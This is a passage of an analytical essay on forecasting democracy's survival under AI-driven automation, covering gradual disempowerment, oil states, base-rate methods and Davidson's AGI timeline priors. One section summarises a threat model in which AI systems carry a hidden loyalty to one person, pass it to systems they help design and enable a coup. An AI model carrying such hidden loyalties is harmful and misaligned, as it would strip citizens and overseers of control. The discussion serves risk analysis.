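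Von Knebel adds that democracies may lose their advantages over dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a central government do so. Automated weapons could also make the loyalty of democratic soldiers less valuable. Other advantages, such as innovation, may never have been large. One study of 132 countries found autocracies generally less innovative, but others found no link between regime type and innovation.

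Citizens could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that elections are only the most visible reason governments serve the public. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in place of officials and soldiers would depend on its citizens much less. Competition with other countries would push governments to make this change. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and protests would have less effect.

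Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry more about someone seizing power deliberately. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey one person. Or the head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to others they helped design, some of which could end up in the armed forces. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace anyone who went on strike.

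Davidson and colleagues stress that this could happen in established democracies, where Treisman's models estimate a very low risk. Treisman attributes 44% of the breakdowns in Polity's data to coups and 49% to elected leaders dismantling democracy from within. Coups have become much rarer, but AI could make them easier again. It could also help an elected leader monitor opponents and spread propaganda.

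Datasets that mainly track elections might not capture gradual disempowerment, though every dataset would probably capture a coup. A forecaster who asks only whether competitive elections continue could count democracy as surviving after voters had lost most of their influence.

### Reasons democracy might survive

The theory may explain why elites conceded the vote without explaining what would make them take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite cannot withdraw voting rights, arguing that people become harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Their own account includes an exception in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. A law of 1850 then took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. That democracy was only a few years old, so it is weak evidence about one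 with two centuries of elections.

Voters in an established democracy would also see automation coming while they still had jobs and could strike. They could use that time to tax AI profits or limit who may command automated forces. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They believe such measures could make the risk very low if work starts early, but acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards.

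Treisman finds that long-lived democracies rarely fail. Institutional inertia, in the form of democratic habits, may protect these countries, but so may their governments' need for citizens' work. Every democracy in his data had that need, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. Only the protection from democratic habits would be likely to outlast full automation.

Treisman's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that rising inequality will make elites turn against democracy. He found no significant relationship between pre-tax inequality and democratic breakdown, and the estimates he could obtain mostly suggested that more unequal countries had fewer breakdowns. None of those countries was as unequal as one where most people had no way to earn a living would be, but the finding still weakens the part of the argument that depends on redistribution.

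New technology can strengthen citizens too. Risse, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, compares AI to roads, which can connect people to jobs or cut them off depending on how planners lay them out. He thinks AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the right efforts. In the early United States, distance kept the public and the government largely ignorant of each other until postal services and newspapers improved. Von Knebel raises the possibility that cheap autonomous drones will let citizens threaten the state again. This would restore some of their leverage but also arm criminals and terrorists.

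On the other hand, Risse also draws on Stasavage's finding that democracy tended to arise where rulers needed their subjects to volunteer information and where people could leave. Rulers with AI surveillance would know what people own and do without having to ask them, and rulers who did not need workers would not mind if they left.

Automation may also stop short of the level these arguments require. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If machines replaced most office workers but armies still needed soldiers and factories still needed mechanics, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

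### Higher incomes with worthless labour

If automation makes a country much richer, Treisman's main Polity model predicts that its democracy will become safer. The model multiplies the hazard of breakdown by 0.54 each time the natural logarithm of income per head rises by 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a tenfold rise in income multiplies the hazard by 0.54^2.3, or 0.24. That would cut the American hazard from 0.04% a year to about 0.01% and raise American democracy's chance of surviving a century from 96% to 99%.

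Garfinkel's argument implies the opposite, because the same machines that raised income would reduce the value of labour. Democracy's chance of surviving a century would fall to 50% if the yearly hazard were about 0.7%, roughly 70 times the figure from Treisman's model after the rise in income.

The two predictions conflict because high income has usually gone along with high wages, educated workers and governments that depended on taxing those workers. We cannot determine from Treisman's model which of these protected democracy. Even the effect of income is uncertain once he adds inequality, state capacity and oil income to the model. Adding these variables also reduces the sample from 3,656 country-years to 2,089. We calculated the last two columns from his coefficients and standard errors.

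| Polity model | Hazard multiplier per log unit of income | Effect of a tenfold rise in income | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.54 | Hazard falls by 76% | Falls by 51% to 88% |
| With inequality, state capacity and oil added | 1.23 | Hazard rises by 61% | From a 74% fall to a tenfold increase |

The second estimate is far from statistically significant, so it does not show that wealth harms democracy. State capacity and income are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate, and capacity appears to provide much of the protection in the larger model. These are reasons to hesitate before applying the 0.54 multiplier to an income ten times that of the United States, which is far above any country's income in the data.

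### Oil states

A better comparison might be with countries that already have high incomes but need few workers to earn them. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from outside sources, usually oil, and little from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an existing example of what AI revenue might do. People who are taxed lightly have less reason to demand a say in government, and the government can use its outside revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. The Gulf monarchies have remained autocratic despite becoming rich. Von Knebel thinks autocracies of this kind might be the most stable, because rulers who provide generous services can also win popular support.

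The statistical evidence that oil harms democracy, an idea known as the resource curse, is mixed. Treisman tested oil and gas income in models based on five measures of democracy. Such income significantly raised the hazard only in the Freedom House model, where each log unit multiplied the hazard by 1.35, so a tenfold rise in income roughly doubled it. In the two V-Dem models, the multipliers were 0.98 and 1.31, and neither differed significantly from 1. Treisman suggests that the resource curse may have operated mainly since the 1970s, the period that Freedom House covers.

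Some of the autocracy blamed on oil may also have existed before it. The Gulf monarchies were autocratic before they exported oil, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea. Venezuela is more troubling because it had been an electoral democracy for 51 years when the Lexical Index recorded its breakdown in 2008. Excluding cases of foreign conquest, that was the longest any democracy in the dataset had lasted before failing.

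Oil states provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many are neighbours with similar institutions and foreign allies, and all of them face the same swings in the oil price. The most relevant cases are old democracies that came to depend largely on oil, of which there are only a handful. Democracy failed in Venezuela and survived in Norway, so oil wealth does not determine the outcome, but we can learn very little about the odds from these two cases.

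Oil states also differ from an automated economy in ways that affect the forecast. Their rulers still need human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines can replace them, automation could be more dangerous to democracy than oil. But an AI company might be able to move its software abroad, while oil stays in the ground where a government can seize it. The theory implies that owners who can escape heavy taxes have less to fear from voters, and so less reason to oppose democracy.

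### Earlier technological upheavals

Another substitute for the missing cases is the set of earlier technologies that changed how people worked, fought or communicated:

| Upheaval | Effect on popular government |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Made large states possible, most of which were autocracies |
| Gunpowder | Helped kings subdue nobles and cities, but later armies relied on large numbers of common soldiers |
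| Printing | Helped people spread dissent, though absolute monarchs were still gaining power in Europe two centuries after Gutenberg |
| Industrialization | Preceded the spread of democracy, but also equipped fascist and communist dictatorships |

These examples show that technology can help or hurt popular government. If we judge that two of the four favoured it, the rule of succession gives the next upheaval a 50% chance of doing so. If only industrialization did, the chance is 33%, and if all but agriculture did, it is 67%. The result depends heavily on how we classify gunpowder and printing, and on the decision to leave out writing, railways and radio.

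Counting each country separately would add few independent cases. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it might provide half a dozen, but there were no states yet for it to transform. Gunpowder, printing and industrialization each spread from one or two places, so each provides little more than one. China had both gunpowder and printing centuries before Europe and remained an empire, which suggests the surrounding institutions mattered at least as much as the technology.

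Only industrialization overlapped with many modern democracies, and it made labour more valuable in the long run. The list is therefore a reason for forecasters not to be nearly certain either way, but it contains no example of what Garfinkel feared.

### Combining the record with a forecast for a changed world

Forecasters need not choose between trusting the record completely and ignoring it. They can use a weighted average:

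P = w·b + (1 − w)·u

Here w is the credence that the process behind the historical record will continue, b is the forecast from the base rate, and u is the forecast if that process changes (a structural break).

Suppose the question is whether American democracy will survive another fifty years. Treisman's Polity hazard implies that b is about 0.98. A forecaster who thinks the old process has a 60% chance of continuing, and would give survival even odds if it did not, gets

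P = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.79.

The answer changes considerably with w and u:

| Credence that the old process continues (w) | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 79% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 64% | 85% |

A more precise b would barely change the result. Replacing Treisman's figure with Przeworski's 1 in 1.8 million would raise it only from 79% to 80%. A forecaster who keeps u at 0.5 and puts the overall risk at 1 in 1.8 million must believe that the chance of a structural break is below 1 in 900,000. Extremely confident forecasts from base rates therefore require extreme confidence that the future will resemble the past, and the base rate itself cannot justify that confidence.

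The credence in a break is the probability that automation arrives early enough to matter, multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it undoes what protected democracy before. Probabilities of 60% and two-thirds would give the 40% used above.

New evidence can change these weights long before any democracy fails. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of American national income going to workers has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Suppose it fell to 40%, and the forecaster thought such a fall four times as likely if a break was under way than if it was not. By Bayes's theorem, w would drop from 0.6 to 0.27, and the chance of survival from 79% to 63%. Another ten years of democracy with the workers' share still at 60% would change w much less, because democracy would probably survive those years whether or not a break was coming later.

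Learning that the historical record is unreliable does not show that the outcomes are equally likely, so it does not justify setting u to 0.5, as forecasters often do when they think the old data no longer apply. Giving each outcome an equal share also leads to partition dependence, where the probabilities change with how the outcomes are divided. The reason for expecting a break from the record usually also suggests its direction. For example, someone who discards the record because they accept Garfinkel's argument already believes that automation would weaken citizens, so they should set u lower than they would if they knew only that something important would change.

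One way to estimate u is to consider different kinds of break. Suppose democracy has a 25% chance of surviving a break that weakens citizens and a 95% chance of surviving one that strengthens them. Then u is 0.5 only if the second kind has a probability of about 36%. A forecaster who puts that probability at 10% gets a u of 0.32, which lowers the overall forecast from 79% to 72%. A forecaster who finds Risse's hopes more convincing and puts it at 60% gets a u of 0.67, which raises the forecast to 86%. These inputs are guesses, but other people can dispute them one at a time, which is harder with a bare 50%.

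The value of u also depends on when the break comes. A 50% chance of survival implies a hazard of about 1.4% a year if the break comes at the start of the fifty years, but nearly 7% a year if it comes after forty, assuming democracy was safe until then. A forecaster who expects a hazard of 1.4% a year after the break, whenever it comes, should set u to 0.5 for a break at the start and to about 0.87 for a break after forty years.

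## Davidson's prior for the arrival date of human-level AI

Anyone forecasting how democracy would fare after full automation has to choose a probability for a situation without precedent, as does anyone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to find a starting point between ignorance and a base rate. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy and later a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

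Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI, but nothing about what their programs can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036, and leaves readers to adjust the answer for what the person doesn't know. He chose 2036 because Karnofsky had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

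### Why he rejected Laplace's rule

Davidson first treats each year since 1956 as a trial and applies the rule of succession. After 64 failures, this gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, even though people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The 64 failures are too few to offset such an optimistic starting estimate.

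The early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. Switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the chance of AGI in the first year from 1/2 to 12/13. The chance in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with yearly trials and 99% with monthly trials.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* finds the same fault in other forecasts. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have implied a 50% chance of nuclear war. The post accepts the rule when a long record is the main evidence, as it may be for the survival of Christianity. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* criticizes the rule's uniform prior because it treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes rarely succeed, so a forecaster should expect very low probabilities more often than a uniform prior implies.

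### A version that ignores the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a modification. If an event has happened S times in T years, the chance that it does not happen in the next t years is

(T / (T + t))^S.

The formula follows from the log-uniform prior, so it gives the same answer whether time is measured in years or months. If two events occurred in the past hundred years, the chance of none in the next fifty is (100/150)², or 44%. If the event has never happened, the forecaster sets S to 1, because setting it to 0 would give the event no chance of ever happening.

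For AGI, 64 years without success imply a 64/80 chance of another 16 without it, which again leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The formula corrects the dependence on units, but its early estimates are still too high. After a single year of failed research, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the second year.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

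- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is the number of imaginary successes in the prior. A lower number makes the forecast fall faster as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses 1.
- The regime start-time is the date from which the forecaster counts failures. "Regime" here means a period of serious effort, not a form of government.
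- The trial definition states what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v).

This formula follows from the general form of the rule of succession. The v imaginary successes must make up 1/N of the imaginary trials, so there are vN imaginary trials. After n real failures, the chance of success is v/(vN + n), and dividing the top and bottom by v gives the formula.

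Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 a year and then sees a hundred years of failure. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/200. It falls to 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, but only to 1/110 with ten. At 1% a year, a century of failure would be somewhat surprising but not astonishing, so Davidson thinks the estimate falls too far with 0.1 virtual successes and too little with ten. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

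With one virtual success, the chance of succeeding at some point in the next m trials also has a simple form:

m / (N + n + m − 1).

If N is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, the result is 4.2%. The formula also gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

### Reference classes for the first-trial probability

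Davidson uses four reference classes to limit the first-trial probability when each trial is one year.

| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 (conservative) and 1/50 (optimistic) | Highest |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
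| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weak |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Lowest |

For the first class, Davidson lists eleven achievements that took a median of 75 years. Because the list includes only successes, he allows for this bias in his conservative estimate. For the limit of 1/130, he assumes that history contains two developments comparable to AGI, and that AGI cannot be more likely than transformative technology in general. He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check the method. If each of ten such projects had a high chance of success, we would have to expect an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade. The class of mathematical conjectures has the best data but resembles AGI the least.

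He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The reference classes therefore rule out Laplace's 1/2, but choosing a value within the range is largely a matter of judgement.

### The estimates for 2036 and 2100

With yearly trials, the central estimate for 2036 is about 4%. But a year should count for more when ten thousand people work on AI than when ten do. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have done on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, gets the same forecast as with yearly trials. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, which produces roughly two and a half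 times as many trials and raises the estimate to 8%.

He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. Computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so he expected many such trials by 2036, which raises his estimate to 15%. He bases the first-trial probability partly on biology. In one version, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, about as many as he estimates a human brain performs in thirty years. In another, he uses 10^41, a colleague's estimate of the operations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. GPT-3, a language model trained in 2020, used about 3 × 10^23.

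His final estimates average over these approaches:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 1956 (85%) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20%) or 2000 (80%) |
| Starting weight of yearly trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight of research trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight of computation trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
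| Starting weight of the view that AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The weights come from intuition, but Davidson then uses Bayes's theorem to reduce the weight of any approach that gave AGI a high probability of arriving before 2020. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third, so the weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%. This lowers the estimate for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

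If the model put no weight on AGI being impossible, it would make AGI certain to arrive eventually. Zabell (1989) describes the same problem in Laplace's rule, which gives almost no chance that any run will continue for ever, however long it has lasted.

### What moves the estimate

The first-trial probability affects the estimates most. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the yearly-trial estimate for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Switching from yearly to computation trials has a similar effect, raising the central estimate from 4% to 15%. Halving the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the yearly-trial estimate only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

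The start date matters little when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The date matters more in the high-end version with research trials, where the later start raises the estimate from 15% to 25% because the 44 years of failure to build AGI before 2000 no longer lower it.

These results contradict the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. In Davidson's model, an estimate much below 5% must come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

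### Objections to the model

AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, because researchers had to make other advances first. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. To see how much this matters, he builds models in which AGI requires several independent tasks, and adjusts them so that the chance of success within a century stays the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred, because the models shift probability from early years to later ones.

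But these models assume only that at least one task remains. If three independent tasks remain, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of completion by 2036, the chance of completing all three by then is 0.8%. A forecaster who knows how much work is left should use that knowledge instead of the prior.

The start date is also open to dispute. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then would cut the estimate to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year contained much less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights years by progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1%. The early start date then lowers the estimate by less, although the weights rely on uncertain figures for ancient economies.

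A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, denies that research has a clear-cut first trial, or that the chance of success on it would be evidence about later trials, and calls the prior useless rather than semi-informative. Davidson partly answers this in the report by saying we can drop the talk of trials and treat the model as a set of probabilities for the total time, research or computation that AGI will require. He expects that other reasonable models with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two. This addresses the objection about trials, but a forecaster still needs a reason to choose 1/300 over 1/1,000, and Davidson's reasons are weak by his own account.

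### Comparison with forecasts made in 2026

Davidson's 8% estimate dates from early 2021. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, mainly because less time would remain. Many forecasts made in 2026 give a much higher probability. The prior leaves out some evidence, including what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. To move from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster must think this evidence is about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not.

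The gap shows that a prior of this kind can become almost irrelevant within a few years if strong evidence about the particular case arrives. It does not show that 8% was a poor prior, since the person in isolation never learns any of this evidence. A forecaster who stopped at 8% was misusing the report. In 2021, Davidson thought the systems of the time were so far from AGI that the model's forecasts for the next few years were too high. He also noted that expert surveys gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades, and told readers to move towards the surveys to the extent that they trusted them.

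We can check the model's assumptions about resources more directly. The central estimate assumes that the most expensive training run by 2036 will cost $1 billion. If companies spend more than that, the model should count more trials and give a higher probability, even without evidence about what the systems can do. As a broader test, Davidson suggested listing the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well his method would have predicted them.

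### Applying the method to democratic breakdown

Davidson thought his framework could in principle apply to political questions, such as when the United States will cease to be the strongest power. He also warned against inferring from Laplace's rule that something will last about as long as it already has. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

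This warning applies to the earlier calculation that democracy, as a trend two hundred years old, has a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years. Laplace's rule assumes that the trend had a 50% chance of ending in its first year. If we reduce that to 1/100, the chance of lasting another thousand years rises to 23%, and if we reduce it to 1/300, the chance rises to 33%.

If automation removes what protected democracy before, a forecaster should start a new count at the transition. A "success" in the formula is now the breakdown of an established democracy. The forecaster can define the start date, for instance as the year when machines first do nearly all paid work, but cannot say when it will come. A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a breakdown within fifty years of the transition, doesn't require knowing that.

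A natural choice of trial is one year in one country, as in the historical hazards, although the outcomes for different countries are again not independent. The historical record also provides candidates for the first-trial probability, but we cannot tell from it which of them would apply after full automation. We cannot derive the number of virtual successes from it either, because that number depends on how much the hazard would vary among automated societies, and none exist. A low number of virtual successes, such as 1, seems reasonable because the historical hazards differ so widely.

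The calculation below is only an illustration. It uses one virtual success and three possible values, drawn from the historical record, for the chance of breakdown in the first year. The lowest is the rule of succession's estimate for democracies more than fifty years old. The other two are Fleck and Hanssen's twenty-year breakdown rates, converted to yearly rates.

| Historical group | Chance of breakdown in the first year | Within 50 years of the transition | In the next 50 years, after 20 without a breakdown |
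|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies more than fifty years old | 1/1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| All democracies, 1800–2015 | 1/70 | 42% | 36% |
| Democracies from 1920–39 to 1940–59 | 1/37 | 58% | 47% |

If we give the three rows equal weight, the chance of a breakdown within fifty years is 35%. The 65% chance of survival could replace 50% as the value of u, the chance of survival after a structural break, if the break comes at the start of the period. After twenty years without a breakdown, the weights would be 41%, 32% and 27%, and the chance of a breakdown in the following fifty years would be 26%.

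The illustration assumes a constant hazard in each row, although the danger of a coup might be greatest when a leader first gains control of automated forces. Its main weakness is that nobody has observed a trial yet. For AGI, 64 years of failure had already reduced the weight on the highest first-trial probabilities, but no comparable record can correct a poor choice of rates for democracy before the transition. Someone persuaded by Garfinkel's argument might add a fourth row with a first-year chance of 1/10, higher than any in the table. Giving all four rows equal weight would raise the chance of a breakdown within fifty years from 35% to 47%.

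## How base-rate and fifty-fifty forecasts have fared when tested

Nobody can yet score a forecast about democracy under full automation. But researchers have scored forecasts about slow political change and about fast technological change, and psychologists have studied what people mean when they answer "50%".

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The longest test began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers once the 25 years were up, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation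 because they had worked or written on it. Nine of the second group counted as experts on borders.

Each round covered 21 candidates for nuclear status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they appeared in both rounds, so candidates gained nuclear status in 5 of 42 cases, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%.

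Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, as with the log score, but the worst score is 1 rather than infinity. They compared the forecasters with three simple rules: always say 50%, always predict no change, and always state the base rate. The table gives the results for 25 years. We calculated the log scores of the three rules, treating a forecast of zero as 1%, as Tetlock and colleagues did for the human forecasters.

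| Forecast | Brier, nuclear | Brier, borders | Log, nuclear | Log, borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| Base rate, with hindsight | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

On the Brier score, fifty-fifty came last, but the choice of questions guaranteed that it would lose to a forecast of no change. If an event happens with frequency b and a forecaster always gives it probability g, the average Brier score is

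b(1 − b) + (g − b)².

A forecast of no change sets g to 0, so its score is b. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that changed in less than 25% of cases over 25 years, so this score had to be below the 0.25 that a fifty-fifty forecast receives. The formula also shows that no constant forecast can beat the true base rate. But nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how often these events would happen over the next 25 years, so the hindsight base rate is a demanding standard. Both groups beat it on nuclear weapons, experts by a wide margin, but only slightly on borders.

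The ranking changes under the log score. Predicting no change on borders did worse than saying 50% every time, because the log score heavily penalizes a forecast of 1% when the event happens, and it happened in almost a quarter of cases. A forecaster who infers from the past that nothing will change can therefore do worse than one who claims to know nothing. The human forecasters often made the same mistake. Their scale had steps of ten percentage points, they were instructed to round very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero.

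### Where expertise helped

Proliferation experts gave an average 25-year probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts had no advantage on borders. They gave 37% to the changes that occurred, compared with 41% from non-experts, and both groups gave 14% to changes that did not occur.

Treisman, whose models of democratic breakdown we discussed earlier, wrote a commentary on the study. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the reply by Tetlock and colleagues, he suggested that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. Building a bomb requires particular technology and a government that wants it, while borders move for many local reasons. Treisman also gave the effect of economic development on democratization as an example of something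 easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. This is encouraging for forecasts of democracy over decades, provided development continues to have the same effect.

The forecasts for individual countries show how a fifty-fifty estimate can come from partial knowledge:

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
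| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |

Non-experts gave every other country in the data an average of 14% or less. They could tell which five countries were serious candidates but could hardly distinguish among them. Three of the five later declared themselves nuclear powers, so an estimate near 50% was reasonable for this group, though it would have been very poor for Sweden or Brazil. Experts separated the countries better, although they rated Iran more likely than not.

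The study also tested a method that uses the base rate as a prior and combines forecasts according to how much information it estimates each person added to the base rate. This method gave the best results over 5 and 10 years, while a plain average was slightly better over 25. The base rates were calculated with hindsight, so the test supports updating from a good base rate but does not show that forecasters can find one in advance.

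Experts did worse in Tetlock's larger project on political forecasts of one to five years, where they struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

### Adjusting forecasts for longer periods

If an event has a 10% chance of happening within 5 years and the hazard stays constant, it has a 19% chance within 10 years and a 41% chance within 25. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for the longer periods by less than this. Proliferation experts came closest to the calculated values. Anyone who extends a short-run base rate to a century by intuition is likely to make the same error and underestimate the cumulative risk.

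Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the forecasts' accuracy at three points in time and extrapolated it past 25 years. Projected accuracy stayed better than fifty-fifty for a century on proliferation, but fell to the fifty-fifty level just after 50 years on borders. Part of this convergence would occur even if forecasters lost no skill. If borders keep changing at the observed rate, a given border has a 40% chance of changing in 50 years, 50% in about 68 years and 64% in a century, so the base-rate forecast for about 68 years would itself be fifty-fifty.

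### AI and climate technology after 2022

Past rates should be less reliable when technology is changing quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 do not include the questions about human extinction.

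The largest surprises were in AI. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

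| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the average log penalty is 2.6 for superforecasters and 1.6 for experts, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty forecast on each outcome. Fifty-fifty is still not a good method for forecasting AI, because it would have done well only if someone had asked in 2022 about exactly the levels that AI later reached. It would also have given a 50% chance to much higher scores, and to a gold medal in 2023.

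The participants expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

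Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

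Some forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was among the best calibrated. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts still appeared to be underestimating AI progress.

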